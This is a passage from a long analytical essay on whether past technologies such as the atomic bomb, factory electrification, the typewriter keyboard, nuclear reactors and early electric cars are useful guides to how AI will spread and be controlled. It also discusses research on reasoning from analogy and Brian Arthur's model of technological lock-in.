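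Neither arrangement can stop other people from making the same discovery. After Hiroshima, physicists everywhere knew that a bomb was possible, which had been the most valuable secret. Similarly, other researchers now know from the joint statement that there is something to find, and two companies had already found weaknesses independently. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued the same month that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

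But the cryptographic secret doesn't have to last for decades. These weaknesses do not affect newer encryption standards, and both companies plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027. Once banks, hospitals and governments have also switched, most of the danger in publishing will have passed, although messages that someone has already copied may still be at risk. The Atomic Energy Commission had no such date to wait for, because nobody could make cities able to withstand a bomb.

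## Whether any past technology is a guide to AI

People who expect AI to change society gradually tend to compare it with electricity rather than the atomic bomb. Electric power took about forty years to transform American factories. If AI takes about as long, governments and employers have yet to make most of their important decisions about it. Other writers think AI is too new for any such timetable to apply. The historian Adam Tooze argues that people compare the present with familiar episodes partly because they know how those episodes ended, and that this makes the present look safer than it is.

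### Forty years to electrify the factory

Most versions of the electricity comparison draw on *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David. American firms had bought huge numbers of computers, yet productivity was growing slowly, a puzzle economists named after Robert Solow. David argued that an observer in 1900 would have found electricity just as disappointing.

Thomas Edison opened New York's first central power station in 1882. In 1899, by David's figures, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. The motors' share of factory power passed half only around 1920, when manufacturing productivity also began to accelerate.

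In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The shafts and belts wasted energy, so owners packed machines close together, often on several floors, and put each one where a belt could reach it. The first owners to adopt electricity usually kept this layout and replaced the engine with a large motor, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor. An owner could then place machines in the order the work required, put up a lighter single-storey building, and repair one machine while the rest kept running. But this often meant building a new factory, which few owners would do while the old one still made money. David estimated that the growth of electric motors accounted for about half the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

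He inferred that computers would also raise productivity late, once firms had reorganised around them. American productivity growth did speed up from about 1995, and economists credited computers with much of the increase, so the analogy produced a good forecast. Analogies are a weaker guide to timing. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that the gains from steam came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Computers raised productivity much faster than steam had. Kishtainy expects AI to raise it faster than the earlier technologies did, but without the spectacular growth that enthusiasts predict.

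Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies the same reasoning to rivalry between countries. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race for AI* (2022), he argues that a country gains more from using a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it. Britain developed a cheap way to make wrought iron in the late 1700s, but iron goods were never a large share of its exports. The technology affected growth only around 1815, after cheap iron had led to precision machinery.

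Ding's main case is machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts. Between 1870 and 1914, Britain, France and Germany were ahead of the United States in science and built very sophisticated tools, but American manufacturers used machine tools in more industries, to make products from interchangeable parts. Ding credits this to the training of engineers. The Morrill Act had created land-grant universities in every state, and many universities set up technical courses for engineers. Britain trained too few mechanical engineers. Germany trained plenty, but they concentrated on theory and had weak links to industry.

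The United States also had a large domestic market and cheap raw materials, so engineering schools probably explain only part of its lead. Ding bases his advice on the schools' contribution. He wants governments to help ordinary firms adopt AI, for example by giving small companies vouchers to spend on support from universities. He also warned that AI might not affect national productivity until the 2050s, four decades after the breakthroughs of the 2010s. As evidence that adoption was still at an early stage, he cited a 2018 survey in which only 3% of American firms were adopting AI. The survey was taken before chatbots brought AI to the general public.

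### AI as a "normal" technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest argument for a slow transition in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use the word "normal" to describe AI today, predict its near future and recommend how to treat it. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, whether a saviour or a threat. The word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

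Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, where legal scholars review recent work, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion is many law firms adopting the tool. Each step has its own obstacles. A developer can train a better model in months, but a law firm must decide who checks the tool's work, who is liable for its errors and what to charge for work that used to take an hour and now takes ten minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that many people tried AI quickly, but they point out that while 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

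If AI spreads this way, institutions have time to adapt, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour making society resilient to accidents and misuse over restricting who may build AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, explained their thesis further without changing it. Interest in their original essay had surged after many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, and they told these new supporters that a single product was poor evidence either way. In November 2025 they set out points of agreement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress towards superintelligence. Both sides accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until developers built a strong form of artificial general intelligence, and that the result would not be normal if this happened soon. This makes the thesis easier to test, but the electricity comparison then holds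 only until the event its critics worry about most.

David, Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why people take a long time to use a technology well, but the public may have less time to choose who owns and regulates it. New York and Wisconsin set up state commissions to regulate electricity companies in 1907, when electric motors still drove only a minority of factory machinery. Owners who rebuilt their factories in the 1920s bought power from companies whose legal position had been clear for over a decade. Control of AI could likewise be settled for the long term within a few years, even if AI takes decades to have its full economic effect.

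### Tooze's case against familiar stories

In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that many comparisons between the present and the past follow the same pattern, in which people who are uncertain turn to history and find a story with a reassuring end. The ending comforts them all the more because it goes unstated. People who warn of a new fascism know that the old one lost, and people who invoke the nuclear arms race know that governments managed it. They also tell the story selectively, mentioning the Manhattan Project more often than Hiroshima. Tooze doubts that people would use these comparisons so lightly if the endings were nightmares. He accepts that a hopeful story can rally allies, but he fears that such stories make people underestimate the danger and, above all, how new the situation is.

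He applied this to AI in a *Financial Times* column in October 2026, which the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*. He gave several reasons why the Manhattan Project is too comfortable a model. The first atomic bombs could destroy a city but not a civilisation, and a risk to all humanity arose only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Scientists, soldiers and officials built the bomb, and they are popularly remembered as having a certain moral seriousness, whereas business leaders with large conflicts of interest now run the AI race. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for limits on the pace of development, many people suspected they wanted rules that would protect their own market position.

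Tooze puts most weight on who pays for a technology. He cites a Brookings Institution study which found that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. Much of this went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed and spending, but the state directed the effort. AI grew out of the private technology and commerce behind search engines and online advertising, after companies had taken over much of the research that governments once funded. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as the race became more expensive. Tooze now sees a potentially world-threatening technology "fuelled by trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering".

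Debt makes a project expensive to stop. Tooze reports a colleague's observation that cancelling the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. The difference in scale supports the colleague's point. The economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh estimates, in a news report quoted in Tooze's *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History* (2026), that investment in data centres and other AI infrastructure will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That is 3.6% of American output a year, about fourteen times the Manhattan Project's share. Only part of the borrowing is through junk bonds, however. The investment firm Apollo, cited in Tooze's *AI in the bond market*, forecasts that by 2030 companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft will make up half of the ten largest borrowers in the US investment-grade market, where lenders consider default unlikely. Their debts are safer than junk bonds,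 but more pension funds and insurers hold them.

Some writing about AI fits Tooze's description. Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), a Cato Institute commentary, tells worried readers in its headline that technology has made lives better. Narayanan and Kapoor have met a similar suspicion. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

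Many historical comparisons are not reassuring. Acemoglu and Johnson chose the cotton gin because it accompanied the expansion of slavery, and Eric Ross uses the Manhattan Project as a reason not to race. Tooze's financial argument also distinguishes AI more clearly from the bomb than from other technologies. American railway companies borrowed heavily in the nineteenth century to build ahead of demand. In 1873 the bank selling bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway failed, setting off a financial panic and a long depression. That history gives good reason to worry about AI debt, but it also shows that such borrowing has a precedent. Tooze relies on a more recent precedent when he recommends thinking of AI as partly *The Big Short*, a film about the 2008 mortgage crisis.

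Specialists in nuclear policy also object to the bomb comparison, which became common after ChatGPT's success. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that Elon Musk rated AI a greater risk than nuclear weapons and that the UN secretary-general wanted an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the trouble with the nuclear analogy, in which two experts point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful, general capability that users can keep improving. This is a structural difference in Gentner's sense, because nuclear policy depends on keeping a dangerous technology away from almost everyone, while an AI company earns its income by giving access to as many people as it can.

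The same critics differ on what should replace the comparison. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the comparison distracts governments from writing practical rules for each sector that uses AI. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, want countries to govern AI at home before they attempt international agreements. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, compares AI to nuclear winter instead, because in both cases the harm would spread through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would disrupt climate and harvests around the world.

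### The record in 2026

AI has spread much faster than electricity did. More than a billion people use AI four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, while 97% of American homes still had no electric light seventeen years after Edison opened his power station. The main reason is that power companies had to run wires to every building, whereas AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own. The slow spread of access to electricity therefore has no counterpart in AI, at least for consumers.

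Reorganising work still seems to be slow. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on software, the field where AI is probably most advanced. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Besides writing the code, someone still had to decide what to build, review it and find users, much as a factory with a new motor still had its old layout. If this gap persists in a field whose workers know AI well, it will probably be at least as wide in hospitals and courts.

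AI revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts. Experienced forecasters with strong records had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached an annualised $100 billion in July. That is still only about a third of 1% of American output, and less than a tenth of the average yearly investment that van Nieuwerburgh projects. Supporters of the electricity comparison can fairly say that AI's share of the economy is still small, though Tooze can reply that investors have already put in money on the expectation that it will become large.

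AI's rapid gains in capability weaken the electricity comparison most. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test. Models reached 94% by September. Electric motors also improved while factories were adopting them, but a motor of 1920 did the same kind of job as a motor of 1900. A firm that reorganises around this year's AI may find that next year's can do the tasks it had left to people.

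In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan answers that testing a model does not show whether products that use it are useful. The software findings support him, but his answer works best while people must turn capability into products, and AI companies are trying to automate that step too. The journalist Derek Thompson describes technology that improves itself as the claimed break with precedent, since cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. So far the evidence is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according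 to The News International.

The year's evidence therefore counts against using electricity's timeline to predict AI's, but it fits David's explanation of that timeline, since the gains still depend on reorganizing work.

### The forecast of 1964

People have thought before that a machine had made history useless as a guide. In 1964, Gunnar Myrdal, Linus Pauling and others sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, about revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. They argued that cybernation would make production almost unlimited while needing less and less labour, which would break the link between jobs and income. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right. In a passage quoted by Free Systems, they called for a transition to a society in which people would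 normally either have no job or do socially valuable work that the market did not count as productive.

American unemployment was about 5% that year and fell to 3.5% by 1969. A large tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War helped, so those five years alone don't refute the forecast. But the number of jobs in the United States has more than doubled since then. In 1966, a national commission on automation concluded that technology eliminates jobs, not work, which was closer to the truth than the forecast.

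The memorandum's signatories noticed what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the displacement effect, in which machines take over people's tasks. They underestimated the reinstatement effect, in which technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Kishtainy explains that displacement dominated early in the Industrial Revolution, when British wages stagnated even as output per worker rose, and that reinstatement grew stronger later. Someone who knew that history in 1964 would have expected hardship in some trades and new work in others.

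The memorandum's failure doesn't show that today's warnings are wrong. The computers of 1964 could not read a letter or hold a conversation, so people could move into any task that needed those abilities. If AI learns new tasks as quickly as the economy creates them, reinstatement will not protect workers as it once did. Kishtainy doubts that this will happen soon. He cites William Nordhaus, who devised tests for whether an economy was approaching runaway growth and found that most of the conditions were far from being met. Much of the economy is physical, and AI would have to learn to cut hair and comfort crying toddlers. That limit depends on progress in robotics, which the memorandum's failure does little to help predict.

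The claim that a technology has no precedent is a historical judgement, because nobody can call AI unlike steam, electricity or the bomb without some account of what those technologies did. "The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum, made such a judgement when it said that cybernation differed from industry as much as industry had differed from farming. The comparison was legitimate, but it needed evidence, just as a claim that cybernation was like the steam engine would have.

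A defender of Tooze could reply that it takes less knowledge to say that no historical analogy fits AI than to offer a new account of it. This is true, but governments still have to act, and they have to base their expectations on something. People who give up explicit comparisons usually keep making implicit ones without noticing, and nobody can check those.

A more useful question is which feature of AI is new and whether a particular lesson depends on it. AI may improve itself, which is a good reason to distrust any timetable drawn from past technologies. But that possibility doesn't affect Straus's objection to the Rust brothers' leases, which applies wherever customers can buy from a rival.

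### Experiments on reasoning from analogy

Psychologists and political scientists have studied whether people reason well from historical cases. In an experiment that the psychologist Thomas Gilovich published in 1981, students read about an invented crisis in which an aggressive neighbour threatened a small democratic country, then advised the United States on how to respond. The basic situation was the same for all the students, but Gilovich varied some irrelevant details. One version was meant to recall the 1930s and the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. In that version, the briefing took place in Winston Churchill Hall, refugees were fleeing in boxcars and the feared invasion was called a "blitzkrieg". In the other, the hall was named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War. The refugees were in small boats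 and the invasion was called a "quickstrike".

Students who read the version with details reminiscent of the 1930s recommended stronger intervention. Yet when Gilovich asked how much the crisis resembled the Second World War and Vietnam, the two groups gave similar answers. The details had apparently changed their advice without their noticing. The students had nothing at stake, and real officials have more information and time. But the setting of a speech about AI can provide a similar cue. Chris Wright announced "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge, where the government had enriched uranium for the bomb, but the location was not evidence about how to organise AI research.

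Analogies also influence real officials. Yuen Foong Khong, in *Analogies at War* (1992), studied how President Johnson's advisers decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. Officials often cite history to justify a decision they have already made, so Khong used declassified records and interviews to find out what the advisers said in private. He found that they used analogies to judge what kind of conflict they faced, how much was at stake, and whether each option would work, was morally right and carried dangers.

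The Korean War was the most influential analogy. It suggested that the United States could stop a communist attack from the north by sending troops. It was also a warning, because China had entered that war in 1950 when American forces approached its border. Khong argues that this combination explains why Johnson escalated gradually instead of withdrawing or using much greater force at once. George Ball, the under secretary of state, told his colleagues that South Korea had had a stable government and United Nations support and had faced an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam had a weak government and faced an internal insurgency. Ball preferred the comparison with France, which had lost a war in Vietnam in 1954 after the siege of Dien Bien Phu, but his colleagues replied that the United States was not France.

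Ball's comparison turned out to be better. Khong's study does not prove that the officials would have chosen differently without Korea in mind, because they also feared for American credibility and for Johnson's position at home. But the records show that experienced officials kept relying on Korea after Ball had correctly listed the flaws in the analogy. Naming the differences between AI and the bomb may have just as little effect on officials who already think of themselves as being in a Manhattan Project.

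Analogies can improve judgement when people use them systematically. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested this in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts and asked which of several listed decisions the parties would make. Some experts used their own judgement. Others had to list as many similar past cases as they could, rate how similar each one was and say which listed decision its outcome matched. An administrator then derived the forecast from their ratings, so the experts could not ignore their own evidence.

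| How the experts forecast | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two cases and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

Unaided experts did only slightly better than chance. The 60% figure needs some caution, because experts who know several relevant cases firsthand may forecast better by any method. The improvement from 32% to 46% is better evidence that the procedure itself helps, though more than half of the forecasts were still wrong.

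Public arguments about AI usually resemble the unaided forecasts in Green and Armstrong's study, or are worse. An advocate picks one vivid case, often after settling on the conclusion. Green and Armstrong's results suggest asking the advocate for several cases and how each one ended. Their experts, though, chose from a short list of outcomes for conflicts that had already ended. The method is more limited for AI because nobody can list all the possible outcomes or has direct experience of anything close to it.

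### Neustadt and May's method

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught the uses of history to officials at Harvard, set out a procedure for judging historical analogies in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advise decision-makers to start with the present and write down separately what is known, what is unclear and what people are presuming. Decision-makers then list how each past case that comes to mind resembles the present and how it differs. The lists take a few minutes, and their main purpose is to keep people from relying on a comparison before they have examined it.

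One of Neustadt and May's examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a virus that seemed to be related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions. With 1918 in mind, President Ford's administration set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people received the vaccine, some of them developed a paralysing illness, and the pandemic never came. Before the programme began, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, had asked what new evidence would make officials change course, for instance by storing the vaccine until the disease had spread. Neustadt and May recommend asking "Alexander's question" about every important presumption.

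Their method works well on the claim that the public still has plenty of time to decide who controls AI because AI, like electricity, will take decades to transform the economy.

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Factories took about forty years to get the main benefits of electricity | How far firms have reorganised their work around AI | Reorganising work will remain the slow step |
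| More than a billion people already use AI | How much AI is speeding up its own development | People, not AI, will have to do the reorganising |
| In software, AI has raised activity far more than finished output | Whether revenue will grow enough to repay the investment | Control stays open for as long as adoption is incomplete |

The comparison with electricity then looks like this:

| Likenesses | Differences |
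|---|---|
| Both have uses in most industries | AI runs on devices that customers already own |
| Early adopters fit the new technology into old routines | AI's range of abilities is widening much faster |
| The largest gains require new ways of organising work | AI might help to design the new routines |

All the similarities concern how firms learn to use a technology, and they support a modest forecast that the economic gains from AI will arrive later than its abilities. They do not support a delay of forty years, because every difference on the list could shorten it. The conclusion about control has even less support, because it depends on the last assumption. None of the similarities support that assumption, and the history of electricity contradicts it, since states began regulating power companies long before most factories had converted to electricity.

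Alexander's question is then what would change the minds of people who hold each view. Someone who expects a slow transition should reconsider if the output of finished software starts to grow as fast as coding activity, or if productivity rises sharply across many industries within a few years. Someone who thinks no past technology is a guide to AI should reconsider if models keep improving through the late 2020s while productivity barely moves. An analogy, or the rejection of one, is no longer useful as a forecast if the people who hold that view can't name any result that would count against it.

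## Whether technologies get stuck on an early path

Early purchases can determine which technology dominates a market long before most of its future users have chosen anything, without any law or lobbying. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the economist Brian Arthur (1989) showed how this could happen even if every buyer chose sensibly. People who expect the first successful AI companies to stay on top usually assume something like his model.

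### Arthur's model of two technologies

Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each buys once. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. But a technology also improves as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience or because users benefit from having the same thing as others. Suppose that a buyer's favourite is worth 10, the other is worth 8, and each earlier purchase of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. If n_A people have already bought A and n_B have bought B, the next buyer faces these values:

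| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who prefers A | 10 + 0.1n_A | 8 + 0.1n_B |
| Buyer who prefers B | 8 + 0.1n_A | 10 + 0.1n_B |

At first everyone buys their favourite, so each purchase raises or lowers A's lead over B by one, with equal chance. Once A is 20 ahead, its lead is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2, which cancels the preference of the people who like B. If they break the tie by choosing the more popular technology, everyone buys A from then on. B takes the market in the same way if it gets 20 ahead.

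The odds follow from a short argument. Let p(d) be A's chance of winning when its lead is d. The next purchase is equally likely to raise or lower the lead, so p(d) = ½p(d + 1) + ½p(d − 1). This means that p rises in a straight line, from 0 at a lead of −20 to 1 at a lead of 20:

p(d) = (d + 20) / 40

From an even start, each technology wins half the time, and the market takes 400 purchases on average to tip. A head start of 5 purchases raises the leader's chance of winning to 62.5%, and one of 10 raises it to 75%.

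The strength of people's preferences matters as well as luck. If the people who like B preferred it by only 1 point, A would need a lead of 10 to win them over, and A would win the market two times in three. With the original preferences, if each purchase added 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of 10 for either technology would decide the market, after only 100 purchases on average. Markets with strong increasing returns therefore tend to settle sooner, when people have less experience of either technology.

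Without increasing returns, an early lead in market share shrinks as more people buy. Suppose A begins with 10 buyers and B with none, and earlier purchases add nothing to the value of either. Each new buyer picks their favourite, and is equally likely to prefer A or B. A's expected share is about 54.5% after 100 more purchases and 50.05% after 10,000. If a technology gets worse as more people adopt it, buyers move towards the one that is behind. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an early version of the model, gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams.

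Late intervention is also expensive in the model, because the subsidy needed to revive B rises with A's lead. When A leads by 30, a government must offer B's natural supporters just over 1 per purchase. When A leads by 100, it must offer more than 8, almost as much as B was originally worth to them.

Arthur kept the model simple by assuming that buyers cannot wait, that they do not consider what later buyers will do, and that nobody owns either technology or can change its price. He suspected that forward-looking buyers could make lock-in more likely, since people who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it. His critics think that foresight and ownership usually prevent the bad outcomes, and they have argued this mostly using the typewriter as their example.

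### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the standard keyboard to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer. The typebars, the metal bars that carried the letters in his typewriter, jammed if a typist struck them in quick succession, and the typist couldn't see the damage because they hit the underside of the paper. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. Remington, the arms maker, took over manufacturing in 1873. QWERTY's lead was still small at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had only about 5,000 of these machines. Competitors soon built typewriters without typebars, which didn't need Sholes's arrangement. Some used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

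David argues that QWERTY won because of touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Teachers taught it on Remington's QWERTY keyboard from the start. An office that bought QWERTY machines could find trained typists, and a student who learned QWERTY could find an office that used it. By then manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY.

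David also claimed that the wrong keyboard had won. August Dvorak, an education professor, had introduced a rival layout in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing on it repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their 1996 article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, describes their search for the Navy's report on the Dvorak keyboard. Several large libraries had no copy, and they eventually got one from a group that promoted the keyboard. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard, and their average speed rose by 75%, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But the report measured the Dvorak group's gain from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the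 first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on such studies and owned the patent on the keyboard. By one later account, he ran the experiment himself.

A 1950s test for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the federal government, favoured QWERTY instead. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten comparable typists who practised on QWERTY. The groups were small, and retraining experienced typists doesn't show which keyboard would be better for a beginner, but it was a fair test of the decision employers faced about whether to retrain their staff.

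Employers' behaviour is further evidence against the ten-day figure. If the figure were right, a firm with a large typing pool would have earned its money back more than twenty times in a year, yet firms did not switch. David had suggested that an employer who pays for training may lose the typist to another firm. That explains why employers might refuse to pay for a skill that takes years to repay its cost, but not why they would refuse to pay for one that does so in two weeks.

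The argument that QWERTY's dominance shows path dependence has held up better than the argument that it was a costly mistake. In *Path Dependence*, a survey of the debate, Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about typing teachers. They showed that typists on other machines also won speed contests, but David had not relied on a single contest. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists for other keyboards, but did not show that any did so when QWERTY was becoming dominant. Ergonomic studies put the Dvorak keyboard's advantage at about 2% to 6%, and Donald Norman, a leading specialist, estimates about 10%. Even the higher figure may be too small to justify retraining. Computers have made changing a keyboard's layout almost free, but few people have done it.

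Remington did not gain control of the typewriter industry when QWERTY became the standard keyboard. Other manufacturers adopted the same layout and competed to sell machines to the same typists. A standard can therefore be hard to replace while the market for products that use it stays open. Whether early commercial control lasts depends on how hard it is to replace the company, not just the design it sells.

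### When lock-in is an error

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), distinguished three degrees of path dependence. They illustrated them with imaginary versions of the contest between the videocassette formats VHS and Betamax:

| Degree | Meaning | Imaginary example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts but does no harm | The formats were equally good, and VHS happened to win |
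| Second | An early choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | Betamax proved better only after VHS had won |
| Third | People could have known of a better choice and made it at a worthwhile cost | Most buyers already preferred Betamax but did not realise that others did too |

Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that anyone has found a convincing case of it in a market. Videocassettes are not an example, because the product that was better for most buyers overcame its rival's head start. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS went on sale in 1977 with a longer recording time, outsold Betamax within months, and was outselling it by more than two to one by mid-1979.

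They argue that avoidable errors are rare because people can profit from correcting them. Arthur had given an example in which everyone ends up with the worse technology. A is worth 10 to each of its first ten buyers and gains 1 with every ten purchases. B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after. A hundred buyers get a total of 1,450 from A, but they could have had 1,750 from B. If a company owns B, however, it can pay each of the first ten buyers 6 to choose it, and each of the next ten 3. After those twenty purchases, which cost the company about 90, B is worth as much to the next buyer as A, and it is soon worth far more. The company can then raise its price and recover the money.

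This is a good reply to Arthur's example, as long as the company can foresee how B will improve and can afford the early losses. Puffert objects that people rarely have such foresight when a technology is new. He argues that Arthur and David were interested in exactly those cases, and that an outcome can be very costly even if nobody could have avoided it.

The reply is also awkward for anyone worried about commercial capture, because the company that moves buyers off the worse technology does so expecting to control the better one and charge more for it later. Buyers as a whole may gain, but, as Puffert notes, the three degrees leave out how that gain is split between them and the company.

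British coal wagons are probably the best candidate for an avoidable error. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them in 1915 as "silly little bobtailed carriages", but British railways kept using them until the middle of the century. The historian Peter Scott, whose work Puffert reviews, estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs for coal traffic by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, and under the rules, railways had to either carry them at set rates or pay their owners substantial compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. They were replaced only after the government had nationalised both the railways and the mines.

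Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that changing the property rules earlier might have cost more than it saved, and Scott did not estimate that cost. But replacing the wagons required no new invention, so the example shows that lock-in can depend on legal rights as well as on technology.

### Nuclear reactors and the navy

Most nuclear power stations use ordinary "light" water to cool the reactor and slow its neutrons. Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990) examines how this design came to dominate when engineers had several alternatives. Britain and France began with gas-cooled reactors, and Canada used heavy water, which contains a rarer form of hydrogen. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to prevail.

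Cowan traced the order in which the reactor designs received money and experience. The US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and paid to develop one that used light water under pressure. The Atomic Energy Commission then asked the Navy's team to help build a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which the Naval Submarine League calls the first purely commercial nuclear plant. The plant began supplying electricity in December 1957. During the Cold War, officials valued a quick demonstration of peaceful nuclear power more than a long search for the best design. General Electric and Westinghouse later lost money selling light-water plants to American utilities at fixed prices. Each plant taught engineers more about the light-water design, which made it the sensible choice for the next customer.

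The navy was the first large buyer of light water reactors, so a public institution gave them their head start. State procurement can put a technology on a lasting path just as private sales can. In this case, the navy's reasons for buying had little to do with supplying electricity to cities.

Cowan also believed that other designs might have been better if they had received as much development. Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that nuclear plants are an example of historical accident, and British experience gives them some support. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors for decades. Dungeness B, the first second-generation plant it ordered, took almost twenty years to produce electricity, and Britain eventually chose a light-water design for Sizewell B. Gas-cooled reactors were therefore tried at length and disappointed their owners, although British engineers never gained the experience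 that worldwide orders brought to light-water designs. There is strong evidence that early orders shaped the industry, but much weaker evidence that they led it to an inferior reactor.

### Electric and petrol cars

In 1900, petrol, electric and steam cars were about equally successful in the United States, but within ten years petrol cars dominated. In *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, Taalbi and Nielsen (2021) test the usual explanation, that electric cars were simply worse, using data on more than 36,000 passenger car models made between 1895 and 1942. In a summary for Scientific American, they report that electric cars cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance. In the 1910s, electric cars averaged about 90 miles on a charge.

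Taalbi and Nielsen conclude that electricity reached too few places in time. They estimated how access to it affected the choice between electric and petrol cars, then used the results to calculate what might have happened with an earlier grid. *Infrastructure killed the electric car* (Bakker, 2021), a comment on the study, reports its main result that electric cars might have reached a market share of 68% to 79% if the grid had developed twenty years earlier.

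Liebowitz and Margolis had already objected to this kind of argument. Supporters of the electric car say its batteries would be far better today if companies had worked on them since 1900, but nobody can know what engineers would have learned. Taalbi and Nielsen's calculation partly avoids this problem because it assumes earlier electricity, not a much better battery. But a grid that arrived twenty years earlier would have changed much else about the American economy, including where people lived and what they could afford. Their estimate is better evidence that infrastructure mattered than of the exact share electric cars would have had.

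Modern data support the mechanism. *Technology Adoption and Early Network Infrastructure Provision* (2022) examines electric car sales and charging stations in 422 Norwegian municipalities from 2010 to 2017. It compares municipalities that received their first chargers with a weighted combination of similar ones that had none. The results fit an indirect network effect, in which chargers make electric cars more attractive and more electric cars make chargers worth building.

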